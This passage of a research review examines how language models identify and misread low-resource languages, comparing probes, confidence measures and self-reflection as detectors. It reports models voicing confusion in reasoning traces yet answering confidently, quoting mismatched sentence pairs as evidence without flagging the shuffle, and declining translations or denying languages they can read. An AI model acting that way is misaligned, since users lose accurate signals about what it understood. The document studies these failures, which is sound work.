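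The researchers tested base models, which have not yet been trained as chat models, and did not ask them to name the languages. They tried a prompt that named the language and had the model translate the passage into English before answering. For the three smallest languages, this mostly lowered the weaker models' reading scores, since knowing that a text is Livonian is of little use to a model that translates Livonian badly.

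### Languages that exist only in the prompt

A model can also decode some text in an unfamiliar language if the prompt contains enough clues. *Evaluating Large Language Models for In-Context Learning of Linguistic Patterns* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles in 40 such languages. The puzzles were in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad, where students work out the words and rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. When the researchers broke the puzzles into steps by hand, the models translated into English about as well as people, or slightly better, but they still struggled to translate from English into the new language.

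Puzzle designers make sure that the examples are sufficient, but ordinary text comes with no such guarantee. In *Rashid*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) enciphered ten languages, including French, Hindi and Turkish, and gave each an invented name. Asked to translate a paragraph with no other help, GPT-5.1 produced unrelated text. The researchers then added dictionary entries for the words, three translated examples and notes on the grammar. Translations into English improved, but only 11.9% of them scored above the worst possible score on a scale that counts errors, compared with 1% of translations from English. The researchers judged the output unusable in both directions. The invented names did not help, because a name is useful only if the model has already learned something about the language under that name.

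English text with invented words gives the opposite impression. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words of English passages with nonsense, but kept the small grammatical words, the word order and endings such as "-ing". They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a sports article published the same day, so the model could not have seen it in training. From "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" it recovered the original's 88 receptions for 884 yards, and it identified the subject as an American football player's contract. But it got both teams wrong and turned seven years of "relative mediocrity" into seasons of "steady growth". *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* describes many of these reconstructions as close to the original. Users may still be misled, because the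 reconstructed sports article reads smoothly even where it reverses the meaning.

One of Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's examples comes close to a conversation in an unnamed language. *The Gostak* is a 2001 text adventure game in which the player reads descriptions and types commands in an invented vocabulary. When a command fails, the game replies, "That's not a dape I recognise." Language models asked what the game's words meant did no better than people who had never played it. After the models had played for a while without human help, they settled on roughly correct meanings. However, the game uses English grammar and responds to every command, which helps the model in ways that a single message in Burushaski would not.

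Bafna and colleagues also cite research on whether models can converse in well-known ciphers, such as those that shift each letter along the alphabet. In those experiments, the researchers tell the model in the prompt to use the cipher, so success would not show that the model can follow instructions in a code it has not identified.

### Replies in a neighbouring language

The closest evidence from ordinary chat comes from *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MultiQ* (Holtermann, Röttger and colleagues, 2024), which tested six open chat models in 137 languages using machine translations of 200 simple questions, such as how many feet a chicken has. The models often replied in a language that was neither English nor the language of the question. Questions in Malay or Javanese often got answers in Indonesian, and questions in Maithili, Konkani or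 Bhojpuri got answers in Hindi. Three of the models answered Luxembourgish mostly in German and Galician mostly in Portuguese. Holtermann and colleagues suggest that such languages serve as a fallback for a wider area, although Croatian questions mostly got answers in Italian, which is not closely related to Croatian.

Many of these replies were correct despite being in the wrong language. Mixtral, the most accurate model overall, was correct in 27% of its replies in a third language and 35% of its replies in the language of the question. For Llama 2 13B, the figures were 50% and 52%. These averages pool very different languages, so they do not show how often a German answer to a Luxembourgish question was correct. An automatic tool identified the language of each reply, and such tools can confuse closely related languages.

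A model that answers a Bhojpuri question in Hindi may have mistaken the question for Hindi, or it may have identified Bhojpuri but been unable to write it. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) shows that models can fail to write in a language even when the request names it. When the models were asked for texts in Fongbe, also called Fon, an automatic tool recognised only 63% of Gemini's texts and 53% of GPT-4o Mini's as Fongbe. It most often labelled the rest as English, Yoruba or French. The tool recognised all of Gemini's texts as Fongbe when the prompt set tight constraints on the writing, but only 12% of its dialogues.

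None of these studies asked a chat model to answer an ordinary message and then name the message's language, so the evidence that chat models understand messages in languages they can't name is indirect. A direct test would ask for both and count how often a model answers correctly but names the wrong language. The Võro results make such understanding likely for languages with a well-documented relative, but the results on unidentified and enciphered text give little reason to expect it for isolated languages.

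### Naming the language and misreading the text

The evidence is stronger for the reverse case, in which a model can name a language but reads it less well. Beyene and colleagues tested the same models on both tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly named the language of 99.2% of sentences from the Nilotic family, which includes Luo, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, and 99.4% of sentences from the Indo-European family, which includes English and Hindi. On multiple-choice questions about short passages, where guessing would score 25%, it scored 58% in Nilotic languages and 87.8% in Indo-European ones. The prompt for these questions did not name the language, but failure to recognise the Nilotic languages is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap, since the model named them correctly almost every time.

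Naming a language takes less information than reading it. A distinctive alphabet, such as Georgian script, can be enough to identify the language, and so can a few accents or very common short words. Reading requires the rest of the vocabulary and the grammar. This is how gpt-oss-20b could identify the language of the kitten problem as Swahili and still triple the wrong number.

A model can give a word the wrong meaning even when the prompt names the language. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) tested whether five small open models could tell if an English word and a French, German or Spanish word had the same meaning. The hardest pairs were spelled the same but had different meanings, such as "gift", which means "poison" in German. LLaMA-3.1 recognised the difference in 6% of the French pairs, 3%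 of the German pairs and none of the Spanish ones.

Showing a model the same word twice biases it toward answering "the same", so those scores exaggerate the problem. In a fairer task, the models chose between two meanings of a single word in a named language, such as "pregnant" and "embarrassed" for the Spanish *embarazada*. LLaMA-3.1 did best, with 65% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Words with misleading lookalikes were no harder than others. These models are small and several generations old, so newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

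### What "I do not recognise this language" tells a user

It is unknown how often models say, unprompted, that they cannot name a language. Chen and colleagues required models to name a language for every sentence, and Zhang and colleagues told models to give their best guess even if unsure. The rates at which models failed to name a language therefore don't measure how often they would admit that they couldn't.

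If the statement is accurate, how much doubt it should raise depends on the language. For a message in Burushaski, the user should suspect that the model has understood very little, since the models tested did no better on such languages than they would have by always picking the most common answer. For a message in Võro, the model may have understood most of it through its similarity to Estonian. The user can judge this better than the model can, because the user knows what language the message is in and whether it has a larger relative. Even a wrong guess at the language can help the user judge, since calling a Võro message Estonian suggests that the model is drawing on a language close enough to be useful, while calling it Hungarian suggests that it is not.

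The opposite statement, "This is Luo", is much less reassuring than it seems. It shows that the model has recognized a few surface features of the text. Gemini 2.0 Flash could almost always identify languages in which it got two in five reading questions wrong. A Luo speaker who asks about the dose of a medicine needs to know whether the model has read the number, the unit and the word "not" correctly, and naming the language doesn't show whether it has.

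## Signs of failed understanding inside the model

When Qwen3-4B misreads a Swahili word problem, its answer may look as confident as any other, but its internal computation may differ measurably from when it reads a problem correctly. It may spread probability over more tokens, or the numbers passed between its layers may form a different pattern. A developer could use such a signal to trigger a warning or a request for clarification, without relying on the model to produce one unprompted.

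Kang and colleagues compared seven detectors that judged whether a model had understood a problem, based on its unaided attempt. The labels came from the translation test, which counts a problem as misread if the model solved it only with the English version in its trace.

### Seven detectors

Three of the detectors use probabilities that the model calculates anyway. At each step of the trace, the researchers took the 20 likeliest next tokens and averaged the negative logarithms of their probabilities:

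c = −(1/20) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₂₀)

This number, the token confidence c, is high when one token has nearly all the probability. If twenty tokens share the probability equally, each has 0.05 and c is about 3.0. If one token has 0.981 and the other nineteen have 0.001 each, c is about 6.6. Average confidence is the mean of c over the trace, and minimum confidence is its lowest value. A low value of either counts as a sign of misreading.

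Input improbability depends only on the question, not on the trace. It is the average of −log p over the question's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. Text unlike anything in the training data should score high.

Two more detectors use a language model as the judge. For self-reflection, the researchers appended a passage to the model's own trace that made it answer YES if it was fully confident that it had understood the problem, and NO otherwise. For an outside opinion, they gave GPT-4.1-mini the problem and the trace, told it not to solve the problem itself, and asked whether the model had understood the problem.

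The last two detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples. One is a text classifier, built on a small multilingual model called mmBERT, that takes the question and the trace as input. The other is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers for that token, called the hidden state. The probe uses the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the trace. The researchers trained both classifiers on roughly 1,200 similar problems they had set aside, and used the same problems to choose the alarm thresholds for the probability measures.

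### How the detectors compare

Plain accuracy is a poor way to score a detector when misreadings are rare. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in Swahili and 100 in German, and misreads 60 of the Swahili questions and none of the German ones. A detector that never flags a misreading is right 140 times out of 200, or 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of misreadings that the detector flags and the share of correct readings that it doesn't flag. This detector flags 0% of the misreadings and leaves 100% of the correct readings unflagged, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

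Kang and colleagues also tested how well a detector could do using only the model's failure rate in each language. Their random baseline raises alarms at that rate. In the example, it would flag 60 of the Swahili questions at random and none of the German ones. It would catch about 36 of the 60 misreadings (60%) and pass 116 of the 140 correct readings (83%), for a balanced accuracy of about 71%. A detector that scores lower is no more useful to the developer than a table of failure rates.

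The researchers tested the detectors on the maths problems of PolyMath-Low and on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and engineering. These are the balanced accuracies, in per cent:

| Detector | Qwen3-4B, PolyMath-Low | gpt-oss-20b, PolyMath-Low | Qwen3-4B, MMLU-ProX-Lite | gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-ProX-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 66.2 | 53.4 | 55.4 | 50.5 |
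| Input improbability | 64.9 | 57.3 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Self-reflection | 61.6 | 50.7 | 59.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini reading the trace | 71.7 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| Minimum confidence | 71.4 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 63.8 |
| Average confidence | 77.8 | 70.1 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| Text classifier | 85.2 | 66.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
| Probe | 85.5 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 60.1 |

The probe comes first in three of the four columns. Its results are weaker on MMLU-ProX-Lite, where it had about half as many training examples. Lucky guesses also make some of the labels there wrong. On gpt-oss-20b's answers to these questions, no detector reached 64%.

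Some of the probe's 85.5% may come from recognising a language in which the model often fails, and the results for single languages partly show how much. Kang and colleagues report these as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of misreadings caught. The probe scored 81.7 in Swahili, but Qwen3-4B misreads about two thirds of the Swahili problems in the test, so a detector that flagged every problem would score about 80. In Telugu, the model misreads between a fifth and a quarter of the problems, so flagging every one would score less than 40. The probe scored 61.8 in Telugu, average confidence 64.5 and the text classifier 67.4. The Telugu results are therefore much better evidence that the detectors can tell a misread problem from an understood one in the same language.

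Part of the signal appears early in the trace. Kang and colleagues used the probe to decide which problems to translate, then repeated this with only the first 512 tokens of each trace, when Qwen3-4B's output averages about 2,600. The shortened version kept 91% of the full version's accuracy gain in Swahili and 47% in Telugu. This pattern would occur if the probe could detect Swahili at once but needed more of the trace to detect which Telugu problems had gone wrong.

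### Unfamiliar text is not the same as misread text

Input improbability, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability, was slightly worse than the random baseline at detecting Qwen3-4B's misreadings, with a score of 64.9%. It caught many of the misreadings in Swahili, a few in Japanese, and none in the other seven non-English languages, including Telugu.

An improbable question can still be easy to read. An English problem about a quokka named Zebedee contains some very unlikely tokens, but counting its leaves doesn't require knowing what a quokka is. A model can also misread the structure of a sentence made of common words. Tokenisation may also distort the measure for some scripts. If a tokeniser cuts each Telugu letter into several pieces, the later pieces are easy to predict from the earlier ones, which lowers the average improbability even when the model can't read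 the word.

The confidence measures do better, probably because they reflect how the model processed the question. A model choosing between several interpretations of a Swahili phrase will spread its probability over several continuations of the trace. So a filter that rejects strange-looking messages before the model answers them would miss most misreadings in Telugu and block some messages the model could have handled.

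### What a trained detector finds and the model does not report

Self-reflection also scored below the baseline for Qwen3-4B, at 61.6%, and no better than chance for gpt-oss-20b. The probe scored about 24 points higher on the same attempts, so the activations contain information about misreading that is missing from the model's answer to a direct question.

Kang and Kim found an even wider gap when they added Yoruba and Zulu. Translating every problem raises Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Zulu from 8% to 89%. In one experiment, the model tried to solve each problem, then reported whether it had understood the question, and received a translation if it said it had not. Its accuracy in Zulu was 5%, so it must have reported that it understood nearly all the problems that a translation would have let it solve. When a probe decided which problems to translate instead, accuracy rose to 78%.

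The comparison somewhat favours the probe over self-reflection, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the model got only an instruction. Some of the gap may come from the model's lack of practice at this kind of report rather than from an inability to express what it contains.

Developers can find a good deal of the warning signal in text that the model has already written, without reading its activations. On PolyMath-Low, the text classifier, a small program that saw only the question and the trace, did almost as well as the probe on Qwen3-4B's attempts (85.2% against 85.5%). *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary text generation, where a baseline using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes. The activations seem to add more for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-ProX-Lite, where the probe beat the text classifier by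 almost 18 points, but the classifier was slightly ahead for gpt-oss-20b.

### Languages that the detectors had not seen

A detector would be most useful in languages for which nobody has labelled examples. Kang and colleagues tried theirs on French, Marathi and Wolof, a language of Senegal and its neighbours, none of which had been in the training examples. These are the F1 scores for Qwen3-4B on PolyMath-Low, with the standard deviation over three runs:

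| Detector | French | Marathi | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 17.9 ± 15.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 33.5 ± 19.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini reading the trace | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.3 ± 6.0 | 40.4 ± 3.6 |
| Text classifier | 26.2 ± 25.0 | 38.7 ± 16.3 | 86.1 ± 5.3 |
| Probe | 9.5 ± 16.5 | 25.0 ± 25.0 | 76.8 ± 13.2 |

The researchers conclude that the trained detectors consistently do better than the others on new languages. The results support this only for Wolof. The probe scored lower than the average-confidence measure in French, and the spreads for French and Marathi are so wide that the order could easily change with another run. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, the probe again did well in Wolof (70.5) and also led in French (44.2), but the text classifier scored only 4.8 in French.

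Even the Wolof result is open to the same doubt as the Swahili one, because Kang and colleagues give no baseline for the three new languages. If Qwen3-4B misreads three quarters of the Wolof problems, a detector that flagged every one would score 86. That would still be useful, since the detector would have identified Wolof as a language the model can't handle without any Wolof examples. But it would not show that the detector can pick out the Wolof problems the model has understood.

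### Confidence in the middle layers

Kang and colleagues' probe reads the last layer, but signals that carry over between languages may be stronger in earlier layers. The studies that suggest this predict whether an answer is right, so they don't distinguish a gap in knowledge from a misreading of the input.

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on a model's answers to factual questions in French and applied it to five other languages. They measured its success by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen3 8B, on one of their two sets of questions, the probe scored 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.80 in Russian, 0.73 in Polish, 0.70 in English and 0.64 in Japanese. A probe trained on Japanese answers scored 0.87 in Japanese, so the activations contain a signal for Japanese, but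 in a form that the French probe mostly misses. On the other set of questions, the French probe's score fell only from 0.78 in French to 0.72 in Japanese.

To find where the signal was, the researchers removed layers from the probe's input a few at a time. Removing middle layers worsened the results most. Removing late layers sometimes improved the results in new languages, probably because the probe had used those layers to learn peculiarities of French. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) also finds signs of what a model does and does not know in the middle and upper-middle layers.

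These results are encouraging for languages related to one with labelled examples, but all six languages tested have plenty of training text. Kyriakou and colleagues expect the probe to do worse on less related languages and on those with less training text. A much simpler measure, the average probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer, also did well. It needed no training and scored 0.81 in both Spanish and Japanese on the first set of questions.

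*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares layers without training a probe. A model normally calculates its next-token probabilities from the last layer. The researchers ran the same calculation on every earlier layer and recorded how much probability each gave to the model's final answer. They tested eight families of models on multiple-choice questions, in a study that covers more than 100 languages.

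In English, these probabilities matched the model's accuracy best at the last layer. In most other languages, the match was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Meta's LLaMA3, and then worsened. The researchers suggest that training aimed mainly at English adjusts the final layers to English output, which makes the model's confidence in other languages less reliable. Across 15 languages, the average gap between LLaMA3's confidence and its accuracy was 22.4 points at the last layer and 14.3 at the best single layer. The gap fell to 6.0 when the researchers averaged layers chosen separately for each language.

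But good calibration is not enough to catch a misreading. LLaMA3 solved 18% of a set of Bengali maths problems, and one measure of its confidence was off by 66.0 points at the last layer but only 1.6 at layer 23. A detector that gave every Bengali answer a confidence of 18% would be almost perfectly calibrated, yet it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Earlier layers had mixed results at telling them apart. Moving to the best layer raised LLaMA3's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.71 but lowered that of Aya, a model built for many languages, from 0.68 to 0.67. Nobody has yet tested whether a middle-layer probe would find more misreadings than Kang and colleagues' last-layer probe.

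### Misreading or difficulty

Kang and colleagues set aside the problems that the model failed both ways and counted every remaining wrong answer as a misreading. A probe that responded to any sign of a coming wrong answer, including the difficulty of the problem, would therefore have scored the same as one that detected misreading.

Other research makes this a serious possibility. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that hidden states encode how hard a maths problem is, beyond what the model's uncertainty about the next token reveals. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, showed how this can mislead researchers. AUROC compares pairs of attempts, one right and one wrong. Some pairs are attempts at the same problem and others are attempts at different problems, so the overall score is a weighted average:

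AUROC(overall) = λ × AUROC(same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(different problems)

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. If each problem has only one attempt, λ is zero, and a probe can score well by recognising hard problems. Bulut tested a probe on a model that had attempted each of 128 maths problems 256 times. The probe read the activations after only four tokens of the trace and scored 0.849 overall. It scored 0.496, no better than chance, when it had to tell right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

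Kang and colleagues' test also has one attempt per problem in each language and run, but its problems are translations of one another, which provides a control that Bulut's problems lack. The 125 Swahili problems involve the same arithmetic as the 125 English ones, so mathematical difficulty can't explain why the probe flagged 86.4% of the Swahili problems and 1.6% of the English ones. Their probe also reads the end of the trace, where there is more to detect than after four tokens. According to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, although early in the reasoning they add little to a measure of difficulty when the comparison is across questions.

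On harder problems, though, difficulty does trigger the probe. When Kang and Kim applied the same method to Qwen3-8B on PolyMath's high level, it flagged 63.5% of the problems that were already in English for translation into English. The probe did better on the easy English problems because the model got nearly all of them right. On easy problems, a wrong answer usually comes from a misreading, so a detector of wrong answers and a detector of misreadings give almost the same results. Their results differ on hard problems because the model can understand a problem and still get it wrong.

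A model may still contain the information needed to tell which problems it needs translated. Kang and Kim trained Qwen3-4B to ask for a translation when one would help, and the trained model rarely asked for one in English or other well-resourced languages. In Yoruba, it asked for a translation of 61.3% of the problems that the original model could consistently solve only with one, and 22.8% of those that the original model could consistently solve without one. In Zulu, the figures were 94.3% and 59.0%. Each comparison is within one language, so the model was not merely reacting to the language. However, the training may have created some of this ability, so the result is weaker evidence about what a model contains without such training.

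A probe meant to detect misreading can instead track the model's judgement of its own answer, just as it can track difficulty. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected cases in which a model endorsed its own wrong answer or rejected its own right one. Probes trained to recognise correct answers often followed the model's judgement in these cases and rated the endorsed wrong answer higher. A confident misreading is likely to be such a case. If the model reads "per hour" as "per minute" and then calculates without difficulty, a probe that tracks the model's judgement will not flag the answer.

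On this evidence, a developer could use a probe to attach the warning "this answer may be wrong" to a reply in Telugu or Swahili, but the warning "I may have misread your question" would need further support. The difference matters because a Telugu speaker could respond to a misreading by rephrasing the question, but would waste time doing so if the model had understood the question and could not solve it. Researchers could test how well the probe distinguishes these failures by running it on wrong English answers caused by mathematical errors and wrong Telugu answers that become correct when the question is translated.

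### Whether models have special access to their own knowledge

A person asked "Did you understand that?" can draw on mental states a listener can't observe. If models had similar access to their own states, self-reflection should be the best way to detect failed understanding, but it is one of the worst. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested for such access in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

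One study tested models on pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The probabilities a model gives the two sentences show whether it knows the rule. The researchers compared these probabilities with the model's answers to questions such as which sentence was better English. The models usually got the grammar right by both methods, so they could follow the questions. But where the models disagreed enough for a comparison to be informative, the strength of preference in a model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25.

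A weak relationship could still reflect some self-knowledge, so Song and colleagues added a stricter test. They checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as one that differed only in the random numbers used to start its training. The answers did not match the model's own probabilities any better. The result was the same when the models had to choose the more likely next word, whether the text came from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense or random strings of words. What a model says about its knowledge of language therefore seems to be something a similar model could have said about it.

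The tests were all in English and measured general knowledge of the language, not whether a model had understood a particular message. Song and colleagues also accept that larger commercial models might do better. Binder, Chua and colleagues had reported in *Looking Inward* (2024) that models could predict their own behaviour better than other models could, but only after training for the task, and the advantage disappeared for some properties of longer responses. Some later evidence for introspection has other explanations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that classifiers with access only to the input did equally well. In another test, models had to notice that researchers had altered their activations, but could not reliably distinguish this from a change to the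 input.

However, a model doesn't need access to its own activations to give a useful warning, because it could notice something odd in the message or its own trace, as an outside reader could. GPT-4.1-mini detected Qwen3-4B's misreadings with a balanced accuracy of 71.7% from the problems and traces alone. Given the same text, Qwen3-4B scored only 61.6%. A model that can't read a sentence will struggle to check its own reading of it, and GPT-4.1-mini probably reads Swahili better, which would help it notice a mistranslated condition.

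## What the final answer tells the user

A user who writes to a chat model in Swahili cannot see its activations and rarely sees its trace. Few people think to ask whether a model has understood them, so a warning usually helps only if it appears in the final answer unprompted. Kang and Kim tested whether models give such a warning when they have misread a maths problem.

### Doubt in the trace, confidence in the answer

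Kang and Kim ran four open reasoning models on PolyMath-Low in ten languages, 1,250 problems in all, and examined only the wrong answers. A first judge, GPT-5.5, received each question and the model's final answer, but not the reasoning trace. It flagged answers that showed a critical misunderstanding, such as mistaking a unit or ignoring a condition, but not those with only minor arithmetic slips.

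| Model | Misreadings, according to the judge | All wrong answers | Misreadings as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 358 | 433 | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 346 | 84% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92 | 157 | 59% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 59 | 142 | 42% |

A second judge, gpt-oss-120b, searched these misread cases for explicit statements of confusion. A statement counted only if it described the question's wording, language, translation or meaning as confusing, ambiguous or uncertain. "Does this mean X or Y?" counted, but "let me understand the problem" did not. The judge checked the trace and the final answer separately. The models often expressed confusion in their traces but still gave confident final answers.

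gpt-oss-20b answered the kitten problem with 55 instead of 40, possibly because the problem uses two Swahili verbs that mean much the same. The sisters are heading home with 7 kittens they have taken (*waliochukua*) from a shelter, and the next sentence gives Patchy three times as many kittens as they took (*waliotwaa*). A reader who doesn't connect the two verbs has to guess which number to triple. The only other count of kittens in the sentence about Patchy is Trixie's 12, which may be why the model tripled 12 instead of 7.

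In the parts of the trace that Kang and Kim print, the model's doubts are about whether *wakielekea nyumbani* ("heading home") means bringing something home or driving home, and whether the 7 animals are kittens or adult cats. It notes that it must decide which interpretation is correct, then settles on 55. If the final answer had repeated these doubts, the user would have learned that the model was struggling with the Swahili, but not that it had tripled the wrong number.

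The only hint of trouble with the language in the final answer is the phrase "7 kitten-children from the shelter", used for the adopted animals. "Kitten-children" comes from *watoto wa paka*, literally "children of a cat". A careful user could also check the calculation for Patchy, 3 × 12 = 36, since whoever wrote the question knows that Patchy's number depends on the 7, but a user who wanted only the total could easily miss it.

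### What the judges' verdicts can support

Part of the difference between traces and answers comes from their length. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, with room for many remarks like "does this mean X or Y?", while an answer may have three sentences. Models also resolve some doubts correctly before answering, and users don't need to hear about those. But according to the first judge, the model had misread every problem in this sample, so a warning would have been justified each time.

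A trace may also be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer. In *Beg to Differ* (2025), evaluators read traces without the final answers and judged whether the reasoning justified the model's conclusion. Accuracy fell from 80% in high-resource languages to 70% in low-resource ones, but the traces' support for the conclusions fell much more. So a trace in Yoruba that shows no confusion is weak evidence that the model read the question correctly.

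The first judge has to read Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, and it may mistake some reasoning errors for misreadings. Another of Kang and Kim's results provides a rough check. Translating every problem into English raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 64.4% to 88.6%, a gain of about 300 problems out of 1,250. The judge counted 358 misreadings, which is plausible but may be somewhat high. The second judge is one of the four models under test, so it assesses its own output as well as the others', although spotting an explicit statement of confusion is fairly simple.

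Because the sample contains only wrong answers, it can't show how often the models express confusion about questions they have understood. Suppose a model warned the user on 80% of the problems it misread and 10% of those it answered correctly. Ignoring wrong answers with other causes, Qwen3-4B would give about 286 justified warnings and 82 needless ones. At the same rates, gpt-oss-120b would give 47 justified warnings and 111 needless ones, because it misreads far fewer problems. A developer would need to know both rates before deciding to copy doubts from the trace into the answer.

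### Sentence pairs that do not match

In the maths test, a judge had to decide whether a model had misread the question. Zhang and colleagues instead put a fault in the input themselves, so they knew there was something to report. In one version of their grammar test, they shuffled the sentences so that the English translations no longer matched, without telling the models.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to check 1,000 answers from each model for any remark that the pairs did not match. Each answer followed 128 sentence pairs, so the models had many chances to detect a mismatch. Such a remark appeared in 0.2% of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers, 3.5% of Gemma 4's and 33% of Qwen3.6's. About half of the remarks in Qwen3.6's answers were that the whole text was shuffled.

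Even with shuffled pairs, each model quoted at least one sentence as evidence in 80% to 94% of its answers, about as often as with matching pairs. In an answer about Mískito, a language of Nicaragua and Honduras, Gemma 4 translated "issues" as *niks munia*. Those words came from a recipe that the shuffling had placed beside an unrelated English sentence. A user who didn't know Mískito would probably have taken the quotation as support for the answer, which happened to be correct.

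Shuffling barely changed accuracy, even for Qwen3.6, because the models mostly answered from memory. Failing to mention the shuffling therefore did little harm to their answers, but it misled users about where the answers came from. The prompt may have discouraged the models from mentioning it, since it told them to use only the text provided and choose exactly one option.

The remark rates count only remarks in the models' visible output. GPT-5.6 Luna reasons before answering, but OpenAI does not release that reasoning, so the model may have noticed the mismatch without mentioning it. To compensate, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna to write out its analysis. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 ran without a separate reasoning trace, so their reasoning was part of the answer.

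### Declining to translate

Some models warn users without being asked. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems on 2,100 sentences about the pandemic in 36 languages. Asked to translate into English, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 62% of the sentences in Dinka, a language of South Sudan. It also declined 35% of the sentences in Kanuri and 18% in Nigerian Fulfulde, two West African languages. GPT-4o declined 3% of the Dinka sentences and 7% of the Kanuri ones, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never declined.

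When Claude refused, it often gave a reason, such as "I don't have reliable knowledge of the Dinka language", even though the prompt asked for a one-line translation without explanations. That instruction may have kept other models from adding warnings to their translations, so the results do not show how often they would warn a user in an ordinary conversation.

Almost all the refusals were for sentences in Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde. These were among the languages that the systems translated worst, so the refusals were well placed by language. It is less clear whether Claude declined the right sentences within each language. It attempted 38% of the Dinka sentences, which may or may not have been the ones it could read best. The prompt also named the source language, so the model could have declined based on the name alone.

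A user may get a badly wrong translation instead of a refusal, as Gemini's Dinka translations show. Four evaluators compared 42 of them with the correct English and rated 38% to 60% as critically wrong and only 19% to 33% as usable. In one, a sentence about antiseptic soap became an instruction that people "should be killed immediately".

Such an absurd translation may alert the reader to a problem. So may GPT-4o's translation of the Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." A plausible error is harder to catch. Gemini took a Dinka sentence meaning that the World Health Organization did not recommend coveralls against COVID-19 and translated it to mean that the organisation had not yet approved masks. An aid worker could easily mistake this for news and pass it on.

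The newer GPT-5.4 never declined, although the researchers had turned its reasoning off. Its Dinka translations scored 9.4 out of 100 on BLEU, the measure of word overlap. In the guide that Bansal and colleagues use, scores below 10 are "almost useless". OpenAI's content filter blocked the translation for 28% of the Dinka sentences, so the user received nothing. GPT-4o returned blank output for 11% of its Dinka sentences, in addition to those it declined. A blank reply spares the user a false translation but doesn't explain what went wrong.

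### When the prompt allows a refusal

Chat models seem to refuse few tasks even when the prompt explicitly allows it. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks in 203 languages. The prompts for translations and short stories told the model to answer "unable to perform this task" if necessary. Across the main tasks, which also included conversation and programming, the models typically attempted more than 94% of requests, and often more than 98%, but were correct much less often.

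GPT-5.4 was the best of the five models at translating into English, averaging 45.5 on CHRF++, another measure of overlap with a human translation. Bansal and colleagues treat 45 as the minimum for a usable translation, so GPT-5.4 probably scored below that in many languages. The models seldom refused to translate in those languages, although they could have.

However, the offer to decline was often hard to read. The researchers machine-translated the prompts, including the offer, into the languages they were testing, and some of the translations were poor. A model that can't read Akan, a language of Ghana, also may not understand an Akan sentence telling it that it can decline. Repeating the test with the offer in English would show how many of the missing refusals occurred because the models couldn't read the offer.

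### Warnings that understate what a model can read

Models also deny knowing languages they can translate. Claude Opus 4.6 answered no when Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether it could write or speak Acehnese, an Indonesian language. But when given an Acehnese sentence, it named the language and correctly translated it as "Today is Nin's first day of school." Llama 4 Maverick denied knowing Welsh but translated *Wyt ti'n byw yma?* as "Do you live here?"

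Some of these cases are weaker contradictions than the researchers suggest, because the question asked only about writing and speaking, and a person can read a language without being able to do either. GPT-5.4's apparent denial of Tagalog is weaker still, because the question called the language "Q34057", a database code. The researchers selected the examples from a larger collection, so the examples don't show how common such denials are.

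The list of languages a model says it supports also depends on how the user asks. The researchers asked for this list in 20 different English phrasings. GPT-5.4 listed 187 languages at least once but only 28 every time. Llama 4 Maverick listed 183 at least once but only English every time. Asking a chat model which languages it knows is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether it will understand a message.

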